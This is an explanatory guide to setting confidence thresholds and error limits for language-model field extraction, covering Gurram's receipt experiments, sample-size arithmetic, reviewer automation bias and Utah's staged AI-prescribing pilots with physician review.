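Adding one to both the error count and the number of accepted fields treats the next field as if the pipeline had accepted it and it was wrong. This prevents the rule from relying on a tiny sample. With no errors in 20 accepted fields, the result is 1/21, or 4.8%. A limit of 2% requires at least 49 accepted fields, even if none has an error.

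The limit applies to the accepted fields as a group. In the example, all three errors are among the 100 fields added when the pipeline lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.95, so the error rate for those fields is 3%. Similarly, if doses share a threshold with many easy patient numbers, the overall error rate could be low even when the rate among doses is high, so doses should have their own limit and threshold.

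The rule also controls the error rate only on average over many possible sets of known fields. With 3 errors in 199 fields, the true error rate could be almost 4%.

### Why the rule fails on real documents

Gurram (2026) of Zasti AI, in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested the rule on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the values were correct. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time using one half to set the threshold for a 10% error limit and the other to measure the error rate. Some experiments used an earlier set of 6,901 fields. Three problems made the rule unreliable.

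Errors cluster by document. A receipt with an unusual layout can cause errors in many fields at once, so 20 fields from one receipt provide less evidence than 20 from different receipts. Gurram estimates that clustering roughly halved the effective number of known fields. With a simple score, the average error rate was 10.5%, slightly over the limit, and half of the 40 runs exceeded the limit.

Goh and Mueller's results also suggest that errors cluster in some documents. On a task with 56 types of personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right and 46% of documents entirely right. If errors had been independent, only about 30% of documents would have been entirely right.

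If the designer uses the same fields to train the score and to set the threshold, the score will look better on those fields than it will on new ones. With a flexible classifier, this mistake produced an acceptance rate of 41.6% but an error rate of 12.7%, and 95% of runs exceeded the limit. When Gurram used separate receipts for the two steps, the acceptance rate fell to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

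Tied scores cause trouble because a threshold has to accept all the fields that share a score or none of them. A software fault set one of Gurram's signals to zero for every field, which reduced the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. The smallest group a threshold could accept contained 245 fields, and 11.4% of them were wrong, so no threshold could meet the limit with confidence. Ties are likely whenever a pipeline relies on stated confidence, because models round it. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used only 13 distinct values on the receipts.

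### How much passes at a 10% limit

After correcting these problems, Gurram compared several guarantees. The weakest keeps the error rate within 10% on average. The others aim for 90% confidence that the error rate is within 10%, but they make different assumptions about which errors are independent:

| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Error rate | Runs over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
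| 90% confidence, independent fields | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, independent documents | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The results for the average guarantee come from a better score than the others, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a stricter guarantee. Even so, the choice is between accepting about a third of the fields, with a nearly even chance of exceeding the limit, and accepting very few.

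Only the strictest guarantee makes an assumption that suits receipts, and it limits the average error rate per document, not per field. It accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 runs. When Gurram also kept the data for the score and the threshold fully separate, the guarantee's acceptance rate fell from 6.0% to 0.6%. More known documents and more accurate extraction would help. On a set of forms where 68% of values were correct, the average guarantee accepted 49% of fields.

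The accepted values were probably better than these error rates suggest. Three people checked 149 of them without seeing the automatic verdicts and found two errors, or 1.3%, though the rate could plausibly be as high as 4.8%. Gurram attributes the difference to overly strict automatic marking, because 21% of the receipt values marked wrong were right. Correcting for that share would lower the 9.6% error rate only to about 7.6%, so the marking was presumably even less reliable for the accepted fields. A designer should have people check the known answers before using them to set a threshold, since errors in those answers can make a pipeline reject good values or accept bad ones.

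### What happens in the review queue

Reviewers may miss errors in the fields they check. Suppose a pipeline accepts 800 of 1,000 fields without review, and 1% of them, or 8, are wrong. The other 200 go to reviewers, and 30% of those, or 60, are wrong. If the reviewers miss a quarter of these errors, 15 remain, nearly twice as many as in the unreviewed fields.

People tend to accept a computer's suggestions too readily, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Extra digits may strengthen this bias by making a guess look like a measurement. The people who went to the Kansas farm mistook a default point for a precise address, and Hambrick and colleagues warned that a chatbot's equations could convince a hurried reader. These examples don't show how often precise numbers mislead reviewers, so a designer has to measure that in the actual review queue.

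Reviewers may also have a legal reason to agree with the software. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, and when an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. The figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

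In another study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Both studies measured blame rather than accuracy, but reading the source before seeing the model's answer is a sensible way to reduce automation bias, because the reviewer forms an opinion without seeing the suggestion.

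For the home-visit order, the review screen could work like this:

| Field | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The address in the note, and both Mill Lanes on a map | Chooses a village |
| Dose | The line with the weight and mg/kg, and the last weight on file | Types the weight before seeing the model's |
| Diagnosis code | The diagnosis in the note, and the names of three candidates | Chooses a name |
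| Patient number | The number in the note, and the registered name and date of birth | Confirms that they match |

Reviewers need a "can't tell" option for every field, and choosing it should lead to a phone call to the hospital. The screen should show why the field needs review, such as "two addresses match". For a location, a map with a circle around the point shows uncertainty better than "53.2000, −0.2000".

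CONSTRUCT can add a written explanation. For an invoice dated 12 February 2024, the explanation was that the extracted date, 2024-02-31, was invalid and didn't match the text. This directs the reviewer to the problem, but a model wrote the explanation, so the source passage should appear next to it.

Utah officials published a draft law on clinical AI in November 2026 that defines meaningful review. A licensed clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft excludes five practices:

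- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs
- reviews that take place once the patient already has the result
- confirmation only that the software worked or that no part of a form is blank
- arrangements in which a clinician's silence counts as approval
- reviews by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge the output

The designer should estimate the workload before setting the threshold. A pipeline that writes 7,000 fields a day and sends 20% to a person creates 1,400 reviews. At 30 seconds each, they would take nearly 12 hours.

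### How large a test has to be

Before the pipeline goes live, the designer should check a random sample of the fields it would accept. A test without errors is less reassuring than it looks. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of 300 correct fields in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 fields without an error, the designer can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size:

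| Fields checked, no errors | The error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. Detecting rare but serious errors requires much larger tests. In Nusrat's test, the strongest models made a tenfold error in about one of every 700 answers. A sample of 300 answers would contain no such error about 65% of the time.

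These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster within documents and this halves the effective sample size, as it did with Gurram's receipts, 300 correct fields can only support an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate. Sampling one field from each document avoids this problem.

An overall sample can also hide a high error rate in one category. Models give less accurate coordinates for remote areas, and they invent more codes for laboratory abbreviations than for most other terms. If the 300 fields are split equally among ten regions, each region has only 30, and a region with no errors in its sample could still have an error rate of about 10%. The designer should therefore set a sample size for each important region and type of code. The overall error rate can then be estimated by weighting each category's rate by its share of the real work.

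### Inserted errors and later changes

Random samples contain few errors, so they are a weak test of whether the checks and reviewers would catch them. The designer can insert known errors, such as ten times the correct dose, a retired code or a point in the wrong village, and count how many get through. Before an order reaches the pharmacy, a program must remove any inserted errors that remain.

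Inserted errors also help to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 inserted errors, they probably catch about 80% of the real ones too. If they find 40 real errors, there were probably about 50, and about 10 remain. This works only if the inserted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Inserting an obvious error, such as a dose of 82,000 mg, would raise the catch rate and make the estimate of missed errors too low.

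After launch, people should keep checking a random sample of accepted fields. The review queue contains only rejected fields, so its corrections can't be used to measure selective risk. A program can also watch for sudden changes in the acceptance rate, the scores or the most common values. Such changes can reveal faults like the one in Gurram's signal, where a software change partway through data collection had stopped one step from running without stopping the program. Gurram noticed only because fewer fields passed under the strict guarantees after the amount of data had doubled.

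A new model requires a new threshold, even if the model is better. When Gurram applied the same procedure to fields extracted by Claude Haiku 4.5, the procedure accepted only 17% of them at the 10% error limit, about half as many as with Sonnet 5. The error rate stayed within the limit on average because the procedure reset the threshold for each model. An old threshold might have accepted far too many fields or too few. The threshold should also be retested after updates to the scanning software or the code registry. Retesting is easier if the designer keeps a fixed set of documents with known answers and adds recent ones.

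### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pipeline can begin with a person approving everything and loosen the review as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review on a system that does this. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults, with three stages of physician review:

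| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before the patient receives the prescription |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample, afterwards |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a system that can choose only from preapproved treatments, doesn't offer oral medicines and doesn't cover severe acne. These restrictions limit the errors it can make.

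Accounts of the human review in Utah's AI prescription program differ. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes two physicians independently approving each prescription in stage 1, reviews at least weekly in stage 2, and, in stage 3, reviews of a 10% sample each month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3.

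To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News. These conditions are sensible, but the samples are small. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 89%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could still be 0.6%. Agreement may also overstate accuracy if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

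The final stage would detect new problems slowly. If the AI wrote 300 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 30. An error that affected 1% of prescriptions would appear in only about a quarter of these monthly samples. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with errors that patients notice.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires the company to follow its approved safety protocol, and any amendment needs written approval signed by all parties. The company's terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

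Other pilots in Utah use larger samples. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can act alone in that class. After that, physicians review about 10% at random. Testing each class separately prevents good results with common drugs from hiding poor results with rarer ones.

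The Utah Department of Commerce describes another renewal pilot that requires more agreement as oversight loosens. Physicians check 250 requests beforehand and must agree with more than 98%, then check 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first check and nine in the second. With that many, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.7% after the first check and 1.6% after the second.

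A system may not advance through its planned stages. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot because it believed renewals require a clinical reassessment. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the pilot was still in its initial phase in November, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request.
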